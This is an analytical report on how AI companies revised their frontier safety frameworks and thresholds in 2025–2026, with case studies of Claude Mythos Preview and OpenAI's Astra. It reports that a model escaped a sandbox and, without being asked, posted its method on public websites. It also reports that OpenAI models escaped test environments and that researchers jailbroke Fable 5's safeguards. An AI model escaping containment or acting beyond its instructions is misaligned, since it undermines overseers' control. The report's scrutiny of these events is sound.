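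When Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it did consider early results from a randomised laboratory trial of novices, some of whom had used Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was probably the same trial, since the designs match and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped to fund both.

### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic said only that checking every conversation required moderate extra computing, and neither it nor OpenAI gave a price for its safeguards in the documents announcing them. OpenAI deliberately set its monitors to catch as much dangerous material as possible, even though this meant blocking some legitimate questions, and its expert testers recorded 25 cases in which the agent was too cautious. Both companies planned exemptions for vetted scientists, which reduce the number of legitimate questions blocked but require staff to check who is asking.

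OpenAI had warned in June that a High finding could mean delaying a release, restricting who could use a model or turning off features, "even if it disappoints users". There is no public sign that their designations delayed ChatGPT agent or Opus 4. The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards through four rounds of attacks and repairs, which must have taken time, but OpenAI has not said whether it had hoped to launch sooner. Anthropic had been preparing since it released Sonnet 3.7 in February.

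Thresholds are supposed to encourage early preparation, so the lack of delays is to the companies' credit. But without a delay, these cases don't show whether either company would have held back a finished product because it lacked safeguards. The safeguards themselves seem to have been a manageable burden, since Google DeepMind kept them in place for Gemini 3 Pro after deciding that the model was below the alert threshold.

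## How companies rewrote their thresholds, 2025–2026

Between February 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all rewrote the safety frameworks they had published in 2023 and 2024. All three changed their thresholds as their models came close to them, which a company should not do if it treats a threshold as binding. Some of the changes made the rules clearer or stricter, but each company also gave itself more latitude, and the companies often released a new model within days of a change.

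| Revision | Date | Next major model |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 2 | 4 February 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, seven weeks later |
| OpenAI, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | o3, one day later |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | 22 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, eight weeks later |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, in use inside the company the same day |

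The short gaps between changes and launches are weak evidence on their own, because these companies release models so often that almost any date falls shortly before a launch. It matters more whether a change made the launch easier and whether the reason for it was new.

### OpenAI removes a ceiling

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place. In the 2025 version, OpenAI removed the two lower grades, including medium, saying they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work", although medium had been the highest score that allowed release. The old way to check a model's safeguards was to rerun the capability tests with the safeguards on. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed, and it can release a model with High abilities if its leaders judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the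 risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's objection to the old method is reasonable. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a test about pathogens, but the low score doesn't measure how easily an attacker could get around the refusals. Testing how well each safeguard withstands attacks makes more sense. But the new method has no score that a model must stay under, so outsiders have lost a simple way to see whether OpenAI has broken its own rule.

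OpenAI also changed which dangers have thresholds. It now tracks only abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that meet four further criteria. Persuasion, one of the four areas in the 2023 version, did not qualify, so OpenAI left it to its ordinary usage policies. It put nuclear weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, on a research list without High or Critical levels. AI self-improvement, previously part of a broader category, got its own thresholds.

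The most disputed new clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

The reasoning is sound up to a point. A terrorist will use whichever model is least protected, so one company's safeguards achieve less once a careless competitor has released an equally capable model. But the conditions for reducing safeguards become easier to meet as competitors become less careful. When a dangerous model is already public, a second one adds little risk, and it is not hard to be more careful than the least careful company. If several companies had such a clause, each could justify a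 reduction by citing a less careful competitor. OpenAI wrote the last conditions to avoid this "race to the bottom", and they would at least require it to disclose any reduction.

The revision probably did not affect the launch of o3 the next day, because OpenAI considered that model below the High level. It mattered more for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI classed as High three months later and released with safeguards. Under the old rule, OpenAI would have had to show that the safeguards brought the agent's score down to medium. The safeguards might well have done that, since the agent refused many of the relevant questions. As for the second test, OpenAI had competitors in 2023 too, and could have written the clause about rivals then.

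OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions and may accept any remaining risk. They also appoint the internal safety advisers and can decide without them, so the advisers cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the leaders' decisions. For models at the Critical level, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but in the same document it said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level.

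### Anthropic's insider footnote

Anthropic's May 2025 revision changed a footnote about which thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly employees secretly working for a foreign government. The new one excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as people who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard.

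Anthropic explained the change in its revision log. The standard existed mainly because a model might help amateurs make biological weapons, and that danger grows when many people can use a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to give many people that access, and relatively few employees could carry out a theft. The standard also applied to models that could automate AI research, but for those models Anthropic worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

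Critics suspected that Anthropic had not met the old standard and had lowered it to match its existing security. They also questioned its reasoning, because Anthropic did not say how many employees it had excluded, and many technical staff at an AI company may need to work with the weights. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so weaker protection against insiders may also weaken protection against outsiders. A thief might also steal a model for commercial gain and then let it spread to people with worse intentions.

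Missing the old standard would have had serious consequences for Anthropic. Once the company had decided that a model needed ASL-3 security, its policy required it either to apply the standard or to find something equally strong at once, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. It also had to pause the training of any comparable model until the standard was in place. Anthropic may have had such temporary measures, in which case it never broke the rule, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

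Of all the revisions, this one looks most like a rule changed to suit a launch. Anthropic's explanation would have been just as good in October 2024, when the company rewrote the list of attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. Since it reached this conclusion only a week before the standard took effect, it had probably learned something about the burden of meeting the standard, and not only about the danger.

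Anthropic had dropped another commitment seven weeks before it launched Opus 4. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. The version of 31 March 2025 replaced this with a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, which Anthropic justified by saying that dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the main version history on the company's website did not mention the removal, although a marked-up copy linked there did. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic could still test Opus 4 against the next biological threshold because it had described the ability that defined it, but it had not said what safeguards a model with that ability would need.

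### The end of the promise to pause

The third version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed the kind of promise the company made. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had committed from the start to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In May 2025 the policy still read, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

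The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, the old policy required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. The new one recommends roughly that level of security to all companies, while Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, and regular checks on how its models behave.

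Two kinds of document take the place of the old requirements:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments" and against which it will grade itself in public. By 2 April it had already achieved two, one of which was to launch the security research projects.
- A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from all of Anthropic's public models and explains why the benefits justify it. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and if Anthropic has cut significant material from the public version.

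Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own safeguards are weaker. The promise doesn't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless. In a later revision, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider it.

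Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And the higher levels might require measures no company could take alone. For example, RAND had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

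Anthropic also argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. That helps its case in one respect, since it changed the rule before the rule had forced it to stop anything. But Anthropic could have made the same argument about rivals in 2023, when it chose to make promises that applied regardless of what competitors did. Since then, it had revised its estimates of how much governments and other companies would help and how soon its models would reach the difficult levels.

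Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", but in his view it never quite had been. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He acknowledged that it had been easy to think the policy was binding. Anthropic had encouraged that impression by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

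### Redrawing the lines

Two weeks before rewriting its policy, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The new policy replaced that threshold with two others. One was much higher and required a model to be able to compress two years of AI progress into one. The other was lower and covered models with enough access and skill to sabotage Anthropic's work. Anthropic thought several of its existing models had already crossed this lower threshold, so it had to assess and report their risk. It had little to gain from avoiding the old threshold, which mostly required security it already had and a written argument that the risk was acceptable.

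Anthropic's February threshold for new kinds of biological weapon covered models that could "significantly help" a well-supported team create a weapon capable of far more damage than past catastrophes. In April, Anthropic acknowledged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that on "a very literal reading" this model and many others already met that description, because they made such teams more productive in general. It said this was not the danger it had meant. On 26 May it changed the threshold to cover models that could stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists.

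The new definition is better, because nearly any useful tool would help a team of scientists, and a threshold that a search engine might cross is no use for deciding when to act. Still, Anthropic changed the rule after finding that its models met it as written. The change spared the company little work, since crossing the threshold would mainly have required it to extend its existing safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers. If a company rewrote a threshold that triggered much more demanding requirements, outsiders would have no good way to tell a correction from an excuse.

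### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind had made its promises depend on competitors a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It reasoned, much as Anthropic later did, that these measures protect society much less if only one developer takes them. In the same version, it recommended security levels for each threshold and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers.

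The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended safety reviews to some models used only inside the company. It also refocused the existing thresholds on expected real-world harm. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the early-warning line for biological weapons that the older Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached. The consequences were small because the company kept the extra safeguards anyway.

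### Correction or escape

The companies wrote their first frameworks before anyone had much experience testing for these dangers, and some of the rules turned out to be bad. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its staff to rush tests instead of running better ones. It had also set a threshold for models that could copy themselves, then concluded that this ability alone did not require ASL-3 safeguards. A company that kept such rules would spend effort on the wrong things, and its staff would learn to treat the framework as paperwork.

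Revisions can also tighten rules. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, its separate governing body, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This suggests that Anthropic was not revising its rules only to escape scrutiny.

Investors, rivals and the public can't rely on a rule that a company may rewrite as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's board must approve changes, which gives some protection against a launch team rewriting the rule. The notice period gives less protection. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the October 2024 version, the company then promised to publish any change before it took effect. Since February 2026, Anthropic has only had to publish a change on the day it takes effect.

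A company could apply any looser rule only to models it had not yet started to train, so that it could still correct mistakes but not loosen a rule to clear a particular launch. Similarly, a pay rise that members of the US Congress vote for themselves takes effect only after the next election. With such a delay, the insider footnote would not have applied to Opus 4, but Anthropic could have made the same change for later models. The delay would be a nuisance when the old rule was plainly wrong, but keeping safeguards a few months too long does little harm.

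### Comparing the companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can move one and still keep this promise, even though the promise sounds stricter than anything in the three companies' current texts.

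METR's comparison of twelve frameworks shows how widely the idea has spread. But it compares only what companies have written, so a clause about halting development counts the same whether or not the company would ever act on it.

The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, also considers conduct. A panel of independent experts grades companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or D−. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than people. The grades depend on the panel's judgement and reward companies for disclosing more, so they are better for ranking companies than for measuring how safe each one is. They also predate Anthropic's third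 policy.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made some of these promises enforceable. Under its main provisions, large developers of the most advanced models must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing.

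So a developer breaks the law if it ignores its published framework or misleads people about following it, but it can legally write a weak framework, or weaken a strong one as long as it says why. Every revision described above would probably have been legal.

The law may not cover the best-known promises. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles legal requirements in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Under that framework, an incident is catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, a much lower threshold than in the voluntary policy. California would probably find it harder to act if Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy.

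Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this light approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose evidence, and gives the state some means of checking it. Ziosi and colleagues see the law as a first step and list choices California still has to make, including how detailed a framework must be. Detail matters for thresholds because nobody can check whether a company has followed a vague one. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations it concerns: one writer now works at Anthropic, another at the California agency that handles emergencies, and an adviser at OpenAI.

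Others want more than disclosure. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group ARI, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" now that companies have reported growing biological risks and found criminals using their models for hacking. In *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, former National Security Agency chief AI officer Vinh Nguyen calls for enforceable standards and independent oversight.

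The European Union goes further on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code must define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and hold back or withdraw any model whose risks are unacceptable. This is close to the original idea of a capability threshold, although each company still sets its own. Companies must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, a much stronger threat than California's.

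New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government has so far relied on agreement with companies. In October 2026, the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path to self-regulation that still left questions open.

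California is now moving beyond disclosure toward mandatory safety standards and oversight. It announced its next steps on 18 November 2026 in the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the state's standards come to include capability thresholds, companies will not be able to rewrite the thresholds on their own.

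## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: a model withheld although no threshold required it

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with almost no human help. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that build or defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

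### What the tests found

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never managed to turn one into an exploit, while Mythos Preview could do both.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known vulnerabilities, 1,507 tasks | 67% | 83% |
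| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 | 181 |
| Complete takeovers across about 1,000 open-source projects | 0 | 10 |

The first result comes from the system card, and the others come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Opus 4.6 needed several hundred attempts to produce its two Firefox exploits.

The Firefox result overstates the danger to the browser's users, because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws and the test left out some of the browser's main defences. Almost every successful attempt also relied on the same two flaws, although Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed them.

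Its work on current software is more convincing. Within weeks, the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Outsiders couldn't check most of these findings in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret. But Anthropic had hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

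In outside testing, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a job that would take an expert more than ten hours. The network had no active defences. The model failed at a similar exercise on a simulated industrial system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted programs.

Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. This evidence was more direct than any Anthropic had had about biological weapons, because researchers can safely test an exploit on an isolated computer. For biological weapons, Anthropic had to judge the danger from exam questions and written plans.

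Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Its hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so any company that builds a model that is much better at coding should expect it to be better at hacking too.

### From training to Project Glasswing

The model showed signs of unusual ability during training. Anthropic's staff normally started using a new model as soon as it passed the tests run during training. But the company worried that this one might damage its internal systems, so for the first time it held a model back for a 24-hour review. Several teams ran about a dozen checks at once. Among other things, they replayed a week of real coding requests from staff and pressed the model to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. They found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and Anthropic gave its staff access to an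 early version on 24 February.

The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic acknowledged that the review had not tested the model enough on the long tasks where such failures tend to occur. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also reported errors in the company's training, monitoring and security, and said the same level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

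The 24-hour review assessed what the model might do to Anthropic. Anthropic decided to restrict outside access after weeks of testing on real software, because of what customers might do with the model. The public learned of the model by accident, when a badly configured website exposed about 3,000 unpublished files on 26 March, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing and the Security Reset in AI* in the newsletter catalaize. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes one of those files, a draft announcement warning that models like this one would far outpace the people defending software.

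Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. It wanted defenders to find and fix as many flaws as possible before other companies built similar models.

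### Why no threshold applied

The policy in force that day, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), set thresholds for four dangers, and hacking by a model's users was not among them. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against all four:

- **Known biological and chemical weapons.** Anthropic could not say with confidence whether the model had crossed this threshold, so it applied protections at least as strong as ASL-3.
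- **New biological and chemical weapons.** It concluded that the model was below this one. Experts found it very good at combining published research but poor at telling workable plans from unworkable ones.
- **Sabotage by the model itself.** The threshold applied, as it had to some earlier models. Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models."
- **Automated research.** Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

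None of these findings required Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic wrote that the risk of catastrophe from new weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone.

The policy probably left out hacking because it was written for the worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and most cyberattacks fall far short of that. But a large one could easily cause a billion dollars of damage, enough to count as catastrophic under the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic did not cite that framework when it explained its decision.

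Hacking was a foreseeable danger. OpenAI had included cybersecurity in its framework since 2023, and Anthropic regularly tested its models for hacking ability. Anthropic could have added a hacking threshold in version 3.1 of its policy, which took effect on 2 April, a week after the company's draft warning leaked and five days before the announcement. Instead, it made small changes to the policy and left hacking out.

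### Judgement without a rule

A company that relied only on its thresholds would have released Mythos Preview to everyone. One can read Anthropic's decision to withhold it as a success of the company's culture. Its staff had spent years asking what a new model might let people do, and they took the answer seriously even though their policy didn't list the danger. No list of dangers will be complete, so a company also needs people who will act on dangers missing from the list.

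The less flattering reading is that the policy covered the wrong dangers. It had no threshold for hacking, the danger for which Anthropic had the clearest evidence by April 2026. Less cautious managers, or managers with a rival a week from launching a similar model, could have released Mythos Preview without breaking any promise.

Both readings are fair, but the second matters more to outsiders, who can't count on the same people making the same choice next time. A threshold can also specify which safeguards would be enough to end a restriction. Anthropic said only that it hoped to offer such models widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output. It gave no test for when those safeguards would be good enough.

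OpenAI had also withheld GPT-2 on its own judgement in 2019, with no rule for when to withhold or release a model, but it published all of GPT-2 within nine months. Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger, and it still restricts the versions of its newer models with weaker safeguards.

### Publicity and commercial motives

catalaize raised the possibility that the Mythos story was "a carefully managed reputation strategy". A model too dangerous to sell is excellent advertising, and Anthropic had investors to impress. By early June it had raised $65 billion and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026). The $100 million in free use also sounds more generous than it was, because Anthropic counted it at its own prices.

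Anthropic may also have withheld Mythos Preview because it was short of computing power. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing members would pay $125 per million output tokens. In June Anthropic released a comparable model at $50 per million, but included it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks because it wasn't sure it had the capacity to serve everyone. If Anthropic couldn't have met public demand in April anyway, it gave up less by withholding Mythos Preview than it seemed to.

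Anthropic does not seem to have answered these suspicions directly, but it has given a consistent reason. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called the model's skill at building exploits one of the primary motivations for the limited release. The system card attributes the decision "largely" to the model's hacking abilities. Both wordings allow for other reasons.

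Anthropic's sales terms in June are good evidence that a shortage of chips was not its main reason for withholding Mythos Preview. It sold the same underlying model in two forms at the same price. Anyone could buy the form with safeguards against hacking, but only vetted organisations could use the form without them. A chip shortage doesn't explain that difference. Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, since the company benefited from it whether or not it had planned to. But the flaws were real, and Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 serious ones by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

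### More partners, and a rival programme

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200. Many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications, sectors the first group had barely covered. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. It did not name the new members, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted.

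The model was finding software flaws faster than maintainers could check the reports, write fixes and get users to install them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, so maintainers had limited time to catch up.

OpenAI had started testing a restricted model of its own, GPT-5.5-Cyber, by early June, according to *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to 16 Countries* (Liyanage, 2026). Glasswing may have encouraged OpenAI by showing that large companies would accept vetting in return for early access. But OpenAI had its own cyber thresholds and increasingly capable models, so it could well have restricted this one without Anthropic's example.

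### General release with safeguards

Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of it on 9 June. Fable 5, for the public, had classifiers, which were broader versions of the automated checks for biological weapons used since Claude Opus 4. Questions detected as being about hacking, and most questions about biology and chemistry, were redirected to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, for Glasswing members, did not redirect cybersecurity questions.

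Outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and did not find one. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible and aimed to make them slow and expensive. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that it needed highly robust safeguards, which it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". It is very unlikely to have developed them in a week. Most likely, the earlier statement described safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Anthropic decided to launch with strong but imprecise ones. It admitted that Fable 5 would refuse many harmless requests. It had also doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch. But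 Anthropic had never published a standard for release, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had met the company's standard or the company had lowered it.

### The export-control order

The US government intervened three days later. It had known about Mythos Preview from the start, because Anthropic was discussing the model's abilities with officials in April. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system through which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models.

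On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The vetted defenders in Project Glasswing also lost access to Mythos 5.

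The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Officials said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

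Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the jailbreak narrow and arguing that the same standard, applied to every company, would essentially stop all new releases. The company supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a clear and fair process. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that all eight other models Anthropic had tested could write the same attack code, including its small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The government's letter had given no details of its concern, so there is little to check Anthropic's account against.

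Still, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after nearly three weeks offline. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on rules for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

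The change also affected OpenAI, which, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month and postponed the public launch. Sam Altman wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to switch off a model a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for the EU to build its own models.

Within three months of the Glasswing announcement, officials were helping to decide who could use the strongest American models. Mythos Preview had made hacking by AI a matter of national security, and the government could act under existing export laws. No company's threshold had given officials this role.

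Anthropic has kept the division between guarded and less guarded models. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, which any qualifying security team can apply to join. Its latest pair, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, again share the same underlying model, and only vetted security and life-science organisations can use Mythos 5.2.

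## OpenAI's Astra, 2026: the first model at a Critical threshold

Anthropic had no threshold for hacking when it decided what to do with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's framework had included one since 2023, and in August 2026 the company found that Astra might have reached the top level, Critical, where its rules restrict development as well as release. OpenAI held back some of the work on Astra, confirmed the finding on 1 September and released the model two days later. This is the closest case to a direct test of a precommitment, but it is a messy one. OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed test environment in July, another escape followed in September, and the company stopped more training because of these escapes than because of the threshold.

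### What OpenAI had promised

Under the 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework, only a model that scored high or below with its safeguards in place "can be developed further". The April 2025 version instead requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking abilities until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

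The older rule depended on a test score. The newer halt ends once OpenAI has decided what safeguards would be adequate, so a company that set this standard on the day it found a Critical model would hardly have to stop. A separate clause requires the safeguards to reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently during development, but OpenAI's leaders judge whether they do.

When OpenAI published this rule, it had worked out detailed safeguards only for the High level. It planned to update the framework first, but on 18 August 2026, eleven days after its first warning about Astra, it was still describing changes to the framework as future work.

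A model meets the Critical definition for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the definition if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

### From warning to release

OpenAI tested Astra for a few days and concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. AI companies had used the same "cannot rule out" standard for biological weapons in 2025. The framework gives some support for using it here, because the extra safeguards also apply to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

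OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on which networks and tools the model could use. The company also told the White House about its plans, which an official there described as voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads were pending a move to more secure systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. Smaller training runs and work on products continued. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News,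 2026) described the pause as upcoming, but OpenAI's own post described it as already past.

OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. With experts directing the assessment, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

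The definition requires "many" such systems, but OpenAI described only these two targets in its post. It may have tested others, but if it didn't, it chose the stricter reading of an ambiguous rule, which a company trying to avoid its own threshold would not have done.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The public version refuses much advanced hacking work. A small group of testers got the strongest cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Anthropic had similarly divided its own model into guarded and less guarded versions in June.

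### Which cause stopped which work

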